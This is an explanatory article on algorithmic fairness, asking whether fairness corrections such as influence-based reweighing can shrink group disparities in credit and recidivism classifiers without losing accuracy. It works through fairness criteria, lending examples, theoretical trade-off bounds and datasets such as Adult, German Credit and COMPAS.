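# Cost-free fairness: can group disparities in machine predictions be corrected without losing accuracy?

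## What does it mean for a fairness correction to cost nothing?

Algorithmic fairness is the area of machine learning research that studies how automated predictions affect different groups of people. Banks, courts and employers use classifiers, which are models that sort people into two classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", using data about them. A classifier trained on past records often gives different results for men and women, or for younger and older people, and researchers have devised many corrections that shrink such disparities. Researchers usually expect a corrected model to be wrong more often than the uncorrected one. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, describes this as the prevailing assumption in the field and cites results that contradict it.

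The phrase "cost-free fairness" comes from Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*. They reported that giving some training examples less weight could make a classifier treat groups more equally, with no loss of accuracy in most of their tests. The significance of such a result depends on which disparity shrinks, by how much, and what counts as a cost.

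### One classifier, two groups

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' income, savings and existing debts, and of whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. A classifier trained on these records gives each new applicant a score, here an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank lends to everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, the bank lends to many people who default, and if it is high, the bank turns away many who would have repaid. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, shows this with an interactive version of the example.

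The best threshold depends on the bank's aim. If the scores are the true probabilities of repayment, a threshold of one half gives the most correct predictions. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) starts from this standard result. The most profitable threshold may be different. Wattenberg and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, in which case a loan is worth making only if the probability of repayment is above 0.7.

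Now suppose the bank tests its classifier on 200 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, half older and half younger (the counts are invented). Age is the protected attribute here, a characteristic, like sex or race, by which the bank should not disadvantage people.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Repaid | 60 | 40 |
| Repaid, and the classifier approves them | 48 | 24 |
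| Defaulted | 40 | 60 |
| Defaulted, and the classifier approves them | 12 | 9 |
| Correct predictions | 76 | 75 |

The classifier is right about 151 of the 200, an accuracy of 75.5%. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive, which here means they repaid. The base rate is 60% for older borrowers and 40% for younger ones. Base rates are calculated from the recorded outcomes, so they would be the same whatever classifier the bank used.

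*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | older) = P(Ŷ = 1 | younger), where Ŷ is the prediction and 1 stands for approval. The fairness gap is the difference between groups in the rate that a criterion requires to be equal. The rates in the table are 60/100 and 33/100, so the gap is 0.27.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced *equal opportunity* in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It concerns only people whose outcome was positive, and requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, older) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, younger), where Y is the recorded outcome. The rate is 48/60 = 0.80 for older borrowers and 24/40 = 0.60 for younger ones, a gap of 0.20. Among borrowers who would repay, younger ones are therefore twice as likely to be refused as older ones (0.40 against 0.20).

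*Equalized odds*, from the same paper, keeps that requirement and adds a second one for the people who defaulted. Their approval rate, the false positive rate, must also match across groups. It is 12/40 = 0.30 for older borrowers and 9/60 = 0.15 for younger ones, a gap of 0.15. Researchers who want one number for equalized odds have to combine the two differences somehow; Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, average them, which would give 0.175 here. (They also use the name "equality of opportunity" for equal false positive rates, so it is worth checking the formula behind the label.)

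Hardt and colleagues proposed their criteria because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy it by approving older applicants who were likely to repay and younger ones who were likely to default, as long as the approval percentages matched. And a classifier that made no mistakes would violate it whenever base rates differed. Such a classifier would approve 60 older borrowers and 40 younger ones, a gap of 0.20, but would have no gap under equal opportunity or equalized odds. That advantage depends on accurate records, since both criteria use the recorded outcome as the truth.

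A bank can also eliminate the gap by refusing everybody. This satisfies every one of these criteria, but the bank would be right about only 100 of the 200 borrowers in the example. A fairness gap therefore means little unless it is reported with utility, a measure of how well the model serves its purpose. In this literature, utility usually means accuracy, but it can also be another score or profit.

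### Where a correction can enter

The bank can intervene at three points. *Pre-processing* changes the data before training, either by altering records or changing how much each one counts. *In-processing* changes the training, for example by adding a penalty that grows with the fairness gap. *Post-processing* leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its outputs. Hardt and colleagues do this by picking a separate score threshold for each group.

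Li and Liu list drawbacks of three other approaches. Altering the records amounts to training on falsified data, which may be legally questionable. Fairness penalties can make training unstable. Post-processing can give worse results than other approaches, and it requires each applicant's group when the decision is made, which a lender may not be allowed to use. Their own method, influence reweighing, keeps the original records and changes only their weights.

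Whichever route the bank takes, it has to divide its data into three separate sets. The classifier learns from the training set. The bank uses the validation set to tune settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and the test set only to judge the result. Li and Liu mostly used 60% of the records for training and 20% for each of the other two sets. The division matters for claims of cost-free fairness because a researcher who tries many settings on the validation set will tend to find one that looks good there by luck. Li and Liu's method uses the validation set both to estimate how each training example affects fairness and utility and to tune the settings, so only the test results can show whether an improvement is real.

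### The cost-free region

A cost needs something to compare with. The usual comparison is the baseline model: the same kind of model, trained on the same data, without any fairness correction. Write U for utility and Δ for the absolute size of the fairness gap. A correction that turns baseline m₀ into model m is cost-free if

Δ(m) < Δ(m₀) and U(m) ≥ U(m₀).

Li and Liu plot models with accuracy on the horizontal axis and the fairness gap on the vertical axis, which is inverted so that a higher point means a smaller gap. A vertical and a horizontal line through the baseline divide the plot into four regions. Models in the upper left are fairer but less accurate than the baseline, which is the ordinary trade-off, and most of the older methods that they tested landed there. Models in the lower right are more accurate but less fair, and those in the lower left are worse on both counts. The upper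 right, coloured green, holds the models that beat the baseline on both. A model directly above the baseline also counts as cost-free, since its accuracy is unchanged.

The position of the green region depends on the baseline. If the bank's original classifier is badly tuned, the lines cross further down and to the left, and a mediocre correction can land in the green region. Li and Liu partly guard against this by using the validation set to tune the regularization (a penalty that keeps the model from fitting noise) of their logistic regression baseline.

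### Four claims that sound alike

"Fairness without a cost" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. In the lending example, suppose that a correction for the equal opportunity gap leaves the predictions for older borrowers unchanged and yields one of these models.

| Model | Younger repayers approved (of 40) | Younger defaulters approved (of 60) | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
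|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 9 | 0.20 | 75.5% |
| Gap reduced | 26 | 11 | 0.15 | 75.5% |
| Gap closed | 32 | 17 | 0 | 75.5% |
| Gap closed, accuracy up | 32 | 14 | 0 | 77.0% |

All three corrected models are cost-free if utility means accuracy, but none is if it means profit. If the lender gains $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, the baseline would earn $6,900 on these 200 borrowers. The most accurate model in the table would earn $5,800, because it approves eight more repayers but also five more defaulters.

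The most modest claim is that a gap can shrink a little without reducing utility. Li and Liu prove this, within an approximation and under some conditions: if the gap is not already at a local minimum, some reweighing of the training examples lowers it without making the estimated utility worse. The theorem does not establish how much the gap can shrink this way.

Closing the gap without losing accuracy is a much stronger claim, and whether it is possible depends on the criterion. Li and Liu accept that a perfect classifier would have to get worse to satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ. They also write that unequal base rates create a trade-off for any classifier, which seems too strong if taken literally. In the lending example, a model that approved all 40 younger repayers and 20 of the younger defaulters would approve 60 people in each group. That would close the demographic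 parity gap, and the model would be right about 156 borrowers, compared with 151 for the baseline. Unequal base rates limit the accuracy of any model that satisfies demographic parity, but a mediocre baseline may be well below that limit.

Researchers sometimes claim that a fairness correction raises accuracy. The definition of cost-free does not require this, and a rise needs a separate explanation, since ordinary training already aims at good predictions and must have fallen short. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites work in which researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. Extra data may be well worth buying, but it costs money, and the new model and the baseline are then no longer trained on the same records.

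The remaining claim is that no feasible model does better on both accuracy and fairness. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines a decision rule as Pareto-optimal if no other feasible rule is at least as good on both utility and fairness and strictly better on one of them. A single model is enough to show that a gap can shrink without losing accuracy, but Pareto optimality is a claim about every feasible model, so showing it takes a proof, or at least a good estimate of what the best models could do.

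The Pareto-optimal rules form a trade-off curve, which gives the best utility attainable at each level of the fairness gap. If the baseline is on that curve, the green region is empty. A cost-free correction therefore shows that the baseline was off the curve. The trade-off remains, because once a model reaches the curve, narrowing the gap further reduces utility. Wilms and Heitz prove that the curve's position depends on the population and on the chosen measures of utility and fairness, and is the same for pre-, in- and post-processing. They also point out that a court in a discrimination case may ask whether the lender could have met its goal with less inequality, and a cost-free correction would be an example of how.

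### Three data sets

Much of the evidence comes from a few public data sets. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) names Adult and COMPAS as the two most popular in fairness research, although *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) already described Adult as old. German Credit is also used often. The sizes and base rates below come from Li and Liu.

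| Data set | Records | Positive outcome | Protected attribute | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Age, split at 30 | 74.2% older, 64.3% younger |
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31.2% men, 11.3% women |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | No recidivism | Race | 60.9% white, 51.8% non-white |

*German Credit* describes each person by 20 features, such as savings, employment and the purpose of the loan. It records younger applicants as bad risks more often, a disparity that *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) also notes. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), users of the data should treat classifying a bad risk as good as five times worse than classifying a good risk as bad. With this weighting, a bank would approve only people whose probability of being a good risk exceeded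 five sixths. Plain accuracy weights both mistakes equally, so it is a poor measure of performance on the task the data set was meant for. Li and Liu's test set has 200 people, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by half a percentage point.

*Adult* is an extract from 1994 US census data. It has 48,842 records (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Adult*, 1996), or 45,222 after removing those with missing values (Grinnell College, *uci census codebook*). About a quarter of these people earn more than $50,000. A useless model that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be right about 75% of the time and have no fairness gap under any of the criteria above. The uncorrected logistic regression of Yang and colleagues is right about 83% of the time, roughly eight points more.

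The *COMPAS* dataset is named after a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's account of the work, defines recidivism mostly as a new arrest within two years, and 2,809 of the 6,172 defendants in the main sample had one. Fairness researchers use the records to train their own classifiers, usually with no recidivism as the positive outcome. ProPublica uses the opposite convention, so its false positives are people wrongly marked as higher risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, it found that the tool had marked 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. With no recidivism as the positive outcome, the tool's true positive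 rates were about 55% for black defendants and 77% for white defendants, an equal opportunity gap of about 21 points.

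## Why would making a classifier fairer be expected to lower its accuracy?

A bank that cares only about accuracy can pick the most accurate classifier. If it also limits the fairness gap, it can only pick from classifiers that meet the limit, and the best of these may be less accurate. Researchers have long reported such a loss. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, quote a 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, who wrote that all methods give up some accuracy to make predictions depend less on group membership. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, still list a loss of utility among the side effects of fairness methods.

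### The best model under a constraint

Let H be the set of all classifiers the bank could use, and let H(ε) contain only those with a fairness gap of at most ε. Every classifier in H(ε) is also in H, so

max U(m) over H(ε) ≤ max U(m) over H.

A stricter limit removes more classifiers from H(ε), so the best attainable utility can only fall or stay the same. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* describes a version of this argument for error rates. If a model already predicts as well as possible for the group with more errors, the bank can equalise the error rates only by making more mistakes on the other group.

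Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study the difference between the two sides of the inequality, which is the utility lost by the best model that respects the limit. They stress that the problem itself causes this loss, although a poor technique can add to it. The loss is zero if the limit allows the gap that the most accurate model already has. For stricter limits, they prove that the loss is convex, so each further cut in the gap loses at least as much utility as an equal cut before it. The proof covers gaps measured as differences between groups, but not as ratios.

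Therefore, if the baseline is the most accurate model, reducing its gap between groups lowers accuracy unless a model with a smaller gap is equally accurate. The reasoning is valid, so the gap can be reduced without losing accuracy only if there is such a tie or one of three premises is false.

One premise is that both sides of the inequality refer to the same people, described by the same features. But the most accurate model for last year's applicants may not be the most accurate for this year's, and a lender that collects new information about applicants has more models to choose from.

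The argument also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Accuracy here means agreement with those records, so if they are biased against one group, a model that agrees with them less often may actually make more correct predictions.

Finally, the baseline has to be the most accurate model in the set. Real classifiers learn from limited samples, often within a restricted family such as logistic regression, and training usually minimises a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes. The trained model may therefore be less accurate than the best one, which leaves room to improve accuracy and fairness together. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, US property tax assessments could be made both more accurate and fairer.

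### The price of moving a threshold

When the premises do hold, the size of the loss depends on whose predictions change. Suppose that each applicant's score s is the true probability of repayment. The most accurate rule refuses an applicant whose score is below one half, and is right with probability 1 − s. If the bank approves this applicant instead, it is right with probability s. The expected number of correct predictions therefore falls by

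(1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s.

Approving someone with a score of 0.49 lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.02, while approving someone with a score of 0.10 lowers it by 0.80. A bank that wants to approve more younger applicants should therefore start with those just below the threshold.

Now suppose that the scores in a group are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bank lowers this group's threshold from ½ to ½ − d, it approves an extra share d of the group. The loss in the group's accuracy is the sum of the individual costs:

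∫ (1 − 2s) ds from ½ − d to ½ = d².

| New threshold | Extra share of the group approved | Loss in the group's accuracy | Correct predictions lost per extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 points | 0.25 points | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 10 points | 1 point | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 20 points | 4 points | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 30 points | 9 points | 0.30 |

The loss in accuracy grows with the square of the distance the decision threshold moves from one half. Moving it twice as far changes twice as many predictions, and each change reduces accuracy by twice as much on average, because the people affected have probabilities further from one half.

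This holds approximately even if the scores are not spread evenly. If f is the density of the group's scores near one half, lowering the threshold by a small amount d approves about an extra fraction fd of the group and reduces accuracy within the group by about fd². Approving a given number of extra people therefore reduces accuracy least when many applicants have scores close to the threshold.

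If the group makes up half the population, lowering its threshold to 0.45 reduces overall accuracy by an eighth of a percentage point. On a test set as small as Li and Liu's for German Credit, a correction that reduces accuracy by this much could appear not to reduce it at all.

The bank can also raise the other group's threshold. Menon and Williamson show that when a classifier may use group membership, the best way to reduce a demographic parity gap is to give each group its own constant threshold, one above the original and one below it. If the two groups are the same size and scores are spread evenly near the threshold, moving both thresholds half as far as one would have to move alone closes the same gap and loses half as much accuracy. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold should move further, because changing the same percentage of its predictions affects fewer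 people. Women make up about a third of the Adult dataset, so their threshold would move about twice as far as men's.

If the classifier may not use group membership, it has to infer it from the other features. The best rule then estimates how likely each applicant is to repay and how likely they are to belong to the favoured group, and sets a higher threshold for those who probably belong to it. This is less precise than using group membership directly, because it also raises the threshold for members of the disadvantaged group who resemble the favoured one.

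The same reasoning applies when utility is profit. With Wattenberg and colleagues' figures, the expected profit on a loan to someone with score s is 300s − 700(1 − s), or 1,000(s − 0.7). A loan to someone with a score of 0.69 loses $10 on average, and one to someone with a score of 0.50 loses $200. Menon and Williamson derive the general rule that a correction reduces utility in proportion to the distance between the score and the threshold that maximizes utility, summed over everyone whose prediction changes.

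The first changes to a classifier's predictions lose little accuracy only if some people's true scores are near the threshold. If the features determined every outcome, all true scores would be 0 or 1, and every changed prediction would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Menon and Williamson illustrate the difference with two simple distributions. The loss rises in a straight line once it starts when the features determine the outcome, and along a curve when the probability of a positive outcome changes gradually. Credit and recidivism data are closer to the gradual case, since lenders and courts cannot be sure what most people will do.

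### How large the cost was in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, apply this reasoning to pretrial detention. They measure utility as the violent crime that detention prevents minus the social and economic harm of detaining people. They prove that without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group. These thresholds are unlikely to coincide in practice, so the constraint is likely to lower utility.

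"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimated the size of this tradeoff from ProPublica's records on 3,377 black and white defendants. It used a new model, trained without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. It then compared rules for choosing whom to detain, each of which had to detain 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS scored as medium or high risk. A rule that applied the same risk threshold to everyone detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, this rule detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

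| Criterion met | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, each lower-risk person whom a fair rule detains takes the place of a higher-risk person, who goes free. These exchanges account for the entire rise. A false positive here is a detained defendant who would not have committed a violent crime. Equal false positive rates are therefore the same as equal opportunity if the absence of violent crime counts as the positive outcome.

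These figures are relative increases in crime among released defendants, so they cannot be compared with percentage points of accuracy. They also apply only to closing large gaps completely. If the increase in crime also grew with the square of the correction, halving the demographic parity gap would raise violent crime by a little over 2%, compared with 9% for closing it completely. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not report results for partial corrections, so their study is good evidence that full correction raises crime substantially, but weak evidence about the effect of smaller corrections.

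Their analysis also shows that equal base rates would not remove the problem. They simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. Applying a single threshold to both led to more detentions and more false positives in that population. The loss of accuracy depends on how scores are distributed around the threshold, and the base rate is only the average of that distribution.

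### Demographic parity when base rates differ

Unequal base rates do add a limit of their own. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. The proof is short. Suppose that a share p of a group repays and the bank approves a share r. If r is larger than p, the bank must have approved at least r − p of the group wrongly, and if r is smaller, it must have refused at least p − r wrongly. Either way, the error rate is at least |r − p|. Demographic parity requires the same r in both groups, and no single number can be close to two base rates that are far apart. If the bank allows a gap of Δ, the lower bound falls by Δ.

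The bound holds for every algorithm, even one given the true outcomes. How much it matters in practice depends on whether real classifiers make fewer errors than it allows. On Adult, where the base rates are 31.2% for men and 11.3% for women, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.199 under demographic parity. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, which had nearly the same base rates (31.0% and 11.3%), the uncorrected neural network's error rates added up to 0.275, well above that limit. The bound therefore does not rule out a classifier that satisfies demographic parity on Adult and is as accurate as this network.

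*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) derives a similar bound on the overall error by multiplying the difference between the groups by the smaller group's share of the population. Women are 32.7% of the people in Zhao and Gordon's data, so the overall error under demographic parity must be at least 0.327 × 0.199, or about 6.5%. An otherwise perfect classifier could satisfy demographic parity with this error rate by wrongly predicting a high income for 19.9% of women. The uncorrected network's error rate was 15.7%, more than twice the bound. The bound would only limit a classifier that predicted much more accurately than Adult's features seem to allow.

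The network nevertheless lost accuracy when Zhao and Gordon corrected it. They used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features, and the first network is penalized when those predictions are accurate.

| Weight of the penalty | Demographic parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
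| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

With a weight of 5, the correction removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly changed the gap. The second loss looks like a failure of the training method, since a better method could have kept the model with the weight of 5 and adjusted a few more predictions. Even the first loss is only an upper limit on the accuracy that must be given up for this much fairness, because another technique might have lost less.

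An older experiment shows how much the apparent loss of accuracy can differ between data sets. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) changed the data before training so that no feature would reveal a person's group. Their repair replaces each value with a typical value for people who rank the same within their own groups. If an income of $60,000 put an older applicant at the 90th percentile of older applicants, and $40,000 put a younger applicant at the 90th percentile of younger ones, full repair would give both an income of $50,000. The order of applicants within each group stays the same. A partial repair moves each value only part of the way.

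Full repair by sex reduced utility on Adult from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, full repair by age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which Feldman and colleagues describe as essentially random. They measured utility as one minus the average of the error rates for people with positive and negative outcomes, so a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%, even on a data set such as Adult, where one outcome is much more common than the other. These results are for a support vector machine, a type of classifier, using only features whose values have a natural order.

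They suspected that the difference lay in the data sets themselves. But demographic parity alone probably doesn't explain the collapse on German Credit. A bank could rank older and younger applicants separately and approve the same share of each group. This would satisfy demographic parity and, if the rankings were informative, still do better than chance. The repair adjusted each feature on its own, and the training set had only about 670 people, so the method and the small sample may have contributed more than demographic parity did.

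### Equal opportunity when outcomes are uncertain

Equal opportunity is easier to reconcile with accuracy, since a perfect classifier satisfies it even when base rates differ. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that this compatibility is guaranteed only when the features determine the outcome. In real data, two applicants may have identical records, yet one may repay a loan while the other defaults. The bank's most accurate rule is then to approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above one half, but this rule may not give both groups the same true positive rate. If every member of one group has a probability slightly above one half and every member of the other slightly below, the rule approves all of the first group and none of the second, which is the largest equal opportunity gap possible.

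Closing a large gap may reduce accuracy only slightly. If the probabilities in that case were 0.51 and 0.49, the bank could approve everybody, and its accuracy in the second group would fall by two points. Pinzón and colleagues also prove that for some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. This holds even if the classifier may use group membership and make some decisions at random. Earlier proofs of such a result covered only classifiers that also protect the privacy of their training data.

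One of their examples, put in terms of 160 borrowers, looks like this (the ages and savings are added for illustration):

| Borrowers | Number | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no savings | 60 | 0.45 |
| Younger, with savings | 20 | 0.75 |
| Older, no savings | 40 | 0.75 |
| Older, with savings | 40 | 0.80 |

The most accurate rule refuses the first row and approves the rest. It classifies 110 people correctly on average, or 68.75%. It approves all 62 of the older borrowers who would repay, but only 15 of the 42 younger ones. The bank can equalise these rates by approving the first row as well. It then approves everyone, and the number of correct predictions falls by six to 104, or 65%.

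The bank could instead refuse some older borrowers, but this is less accurate. Suppose it starts by approving everyone, then lowers both groups' true positive rates by one percentage point. Refusing enough younger borrowers without savings adds about 0.09 correct predictions, but refusing enough older borrowers loses about 0.41, because even the riskiest of them will probably repay. No compromise between the two rules is therefore more accurate than approving everyone.

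The example depends on the fact that no older borrower has a probability of repayment below one half. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and still be more accurate than any constant answer whenever each group includes some people whose probability of repayment is above one half and some whose probability is below. If refusing everyone is the best constant answer, the bank can approve a few likely repayers in each group, in proportions that keep the true positive rates equal, and each approval raises its expected accuracy. If approving everyone is the best constant answer, the bank can refuse a few unlikely repayers in the same way. The journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024), goes further and characterises the populations in which equal opportunity is compatible with better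 accuracy than a constant answer.

Most populations of borrowers or defendants probably meet the simpler condition, since each group usually contains both good and bad risks. Meeting it rules out only the worst case, in which a fair classifier is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. The most accurate rule may still violate equal opportunity, and the accuracy lost by correcting it then depends, as before, on how many people in each group have scores near one half.

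## How can reweighing the training examples promise fairness at no cost?

The usual argument that fairness reduces accuracy assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, but Li and Liu doubt this. They suppose that group membership sometimes affected these outcomes, or labels, perhaps without anyone noticing. Some unqualified members of the favoured group would then have positive labels, and some qualified members of the other group would have negative ones. A classifier trained on these examples learns the mistakes too. Li and Liu want to give the mislabelled examples less weight and leave the rest unchanged, so that the model becomes fairer but still learns from the good data.

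But nobody knows which labels are wrong, so influence reweighing estimates how the fairness gap and the utility would change if each training example counted less. It then picks weights that should close the gap without lowering utility.

### One weight for a whole subgroup

Most older schemes give the same weight to everyone who shares a group and a label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, compare how common each combination is with how common it would be if group and label were unrelated:

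weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who got the job | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men who did not | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women who got the job | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women who did not | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

Women are half of the applicants, and 60% of all applicants got the job. If sex made no difference, successful women would be 30% of the data. They are only 20%, so reweighing counts each of them 1.5 times. After reweighing, the success rate is 60% for both sexes.

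The weights thus push a model towards demographic parity, even if the user wants equal error rates. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. In their simulations, the scheme could raise the number of missed cases in one group while overall accuracy hardly changed.

A shared weight also ignores differences within the subgroup. Kamiran and Calders trained a simple model on the same ten applicants. It gave one of the unsuccessful women a 40% probability of getting the job, and the other two 2% each. If one of the three rejections was a mistake, it was probably the first woman's, but all three women get a weight of 0.67. Li and Liu instead calculate a separate weight for each example.

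### Estimating a change without retraining

A classifier such as logistic regression has a list of parameters, θ, one for each feature. For each training example zᵢ, the loss ℓ(zᵢ; θ) measures how badly the model fits the label. Logistic regression uses the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcome, so the loss is 0.11 if this probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training finds the parameters θ̂ with the smallest total loss.

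Reweighing changes the total to

Σ (1 − wᵢ) ℓ(zᵢ; θ),

where wᵢ is the share of example i's weight that the bank removes. If wᵢ is 0, the example counts fully, and if wᵢ is 1, it drops out. The bank could find the effect of any choice of w by retraining the model, but it cannot do so for every possible choice. An influence function estimates the effect from the original model alone. For any smooth quantity f that depends on the parameters, the estimated change is

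I(w) = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ wᵢgᵢ.

- gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂. It lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter rises, and so gives the direction in which the parameters tend to move when the example counts less.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the combined gradients into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where the loss curves sharply.
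- ∇f(θ̂) is the gradient of f, which converts the change in the parameters into a change in f.

The formula follows from the fact that the gradients of all training examples cancel out at θ̂, since otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the total loss. Suppose the bank removes only a fraction t of the planned weight. At the new optimum the reweighed gradients must cancel again:

Σ (1 − twᵢ) ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ) = 0.

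Differentiating this with respect to t at t = 0 gives H(dθ/dt) = Σ wᵢgᵢ, so the parameters initially change at the rate H⁻¹ Σ wᵢgᵢ. The influence-function estimate holds this rate constant until all of the planned weight is removed.

A one-parameter example shows how good this assumption is. Suppose a model predicts the same income θ for everybody, and its loss for each person is ½(θ − y)², where y is the person's true income. The best θ is then the average income, which is $50,000 for incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $110,000. The top earner's gradient is 50,000 − 110,000 = −60,000, and H is 5, because each person adds 1 to the curvature. The estimated effect of removing the top earner is −60,000/5 = −$12,000, which would leave an average of $38,000. The other four actually average $35,000.

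In this model, removing k of n people changes the average by n/(n − k) times the estimate. The error is negligible when the bank removes one person among thousands. But if it removes a quarter of the people, the true change is a third larger than the estimate.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found a similar pattern in real data. From each of five datasets they chose 1,700 groups of examples, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly (the rank correlations were 0.89 to 0.99), but were often far off in size and usually too small. They were not reliably too small for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test example. Li and Liu made the same kind of check on Adult and found that the estimates were very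 accurate for single examples, and less accurate but still highly correlated with the true effects for groups of 250.

The formula also adds up the effects of individual examples, which makes good weights much easier to find but ignores interactions between examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the most influential examples tend to resemble one another, so their effects overlap. Adding up individual effects can also underestimate the combined effect. Koh and colleagues describe a cluster of similar examples where removing one changes the model little, because the others remain, but removing all of them changes it a lot.

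### Influence on the gap and on the loss

Li and Liu apply the formula to two quantities, both measured on the validation set. One represents the fairness gap. The true gap is unsuitable, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decisions, and its gradient is then zero. For equal opportunity, they replace it with the difference between the groups' average losses among people with positive outcomes. In the lending example this is

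f(θ) = |average loss for older repayers − average loss for younger repayers|.

For demographic parity, they use the difference between the groups' average predictions.

The substitute can differ from the true gap. If the model gave every older repayer a probability of 0.9 and every younger repayer 0.7, the average losses would be 0.11 and 0.36, a difference of 0.25. But with a threshold of one half, the bank would approve all of them, so the true gap would be zero.

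The other quantity is the total validation loss, which stands in for utility. The estimated effects of removing example i completely are

I_fair(i) = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹gᵢ

I_util(i) = Σⱼ ∇ℓ(zⱼ; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹gᵢ,

where j runs over the validation set. A negative value means that removing the example should lower the gap or the loss. The calculation needs to know which group people belong to only for the validation set.

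The second formula needs the validation set because the gradients cancel out on the training set, so every example's estimated influence on the total loss would be zero. On other data they usually don't cancel, so removing some examples lowers the loss. Li and Liu retrained a model on Adult 500 times, leaving out a different randomly chosen example each time, and found some examples whose removal lowered both the loss and the equal opportunity gap.

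These examples are not necessarily mislabelled. The formulas don't measure whether a label is correct, and a correctly labelled but unusual example can also worsen a model's results on the validation set.

### Why a suitable reweighing exists

Li and Liu's theorem concerns the estimated effects. It establishes that some choice of w, with every wᵢ between 0 and 1, has I_fair(w) < 0 and I_util(w) ≤ 0, under four conditions:

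- The loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point.
- The fairness gap is not already at a local optimum.
- The gradient of the gap and the gradient of the validation loss are linearly independent, so neither is a multiple of the other.
- The training examples' gradients span all D dimensions, where D is the number of parameters. Some combination of weight changes can then push the parameters in any direction.

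The proof first looks for a good push on the parameters, and then for weights that produce it.

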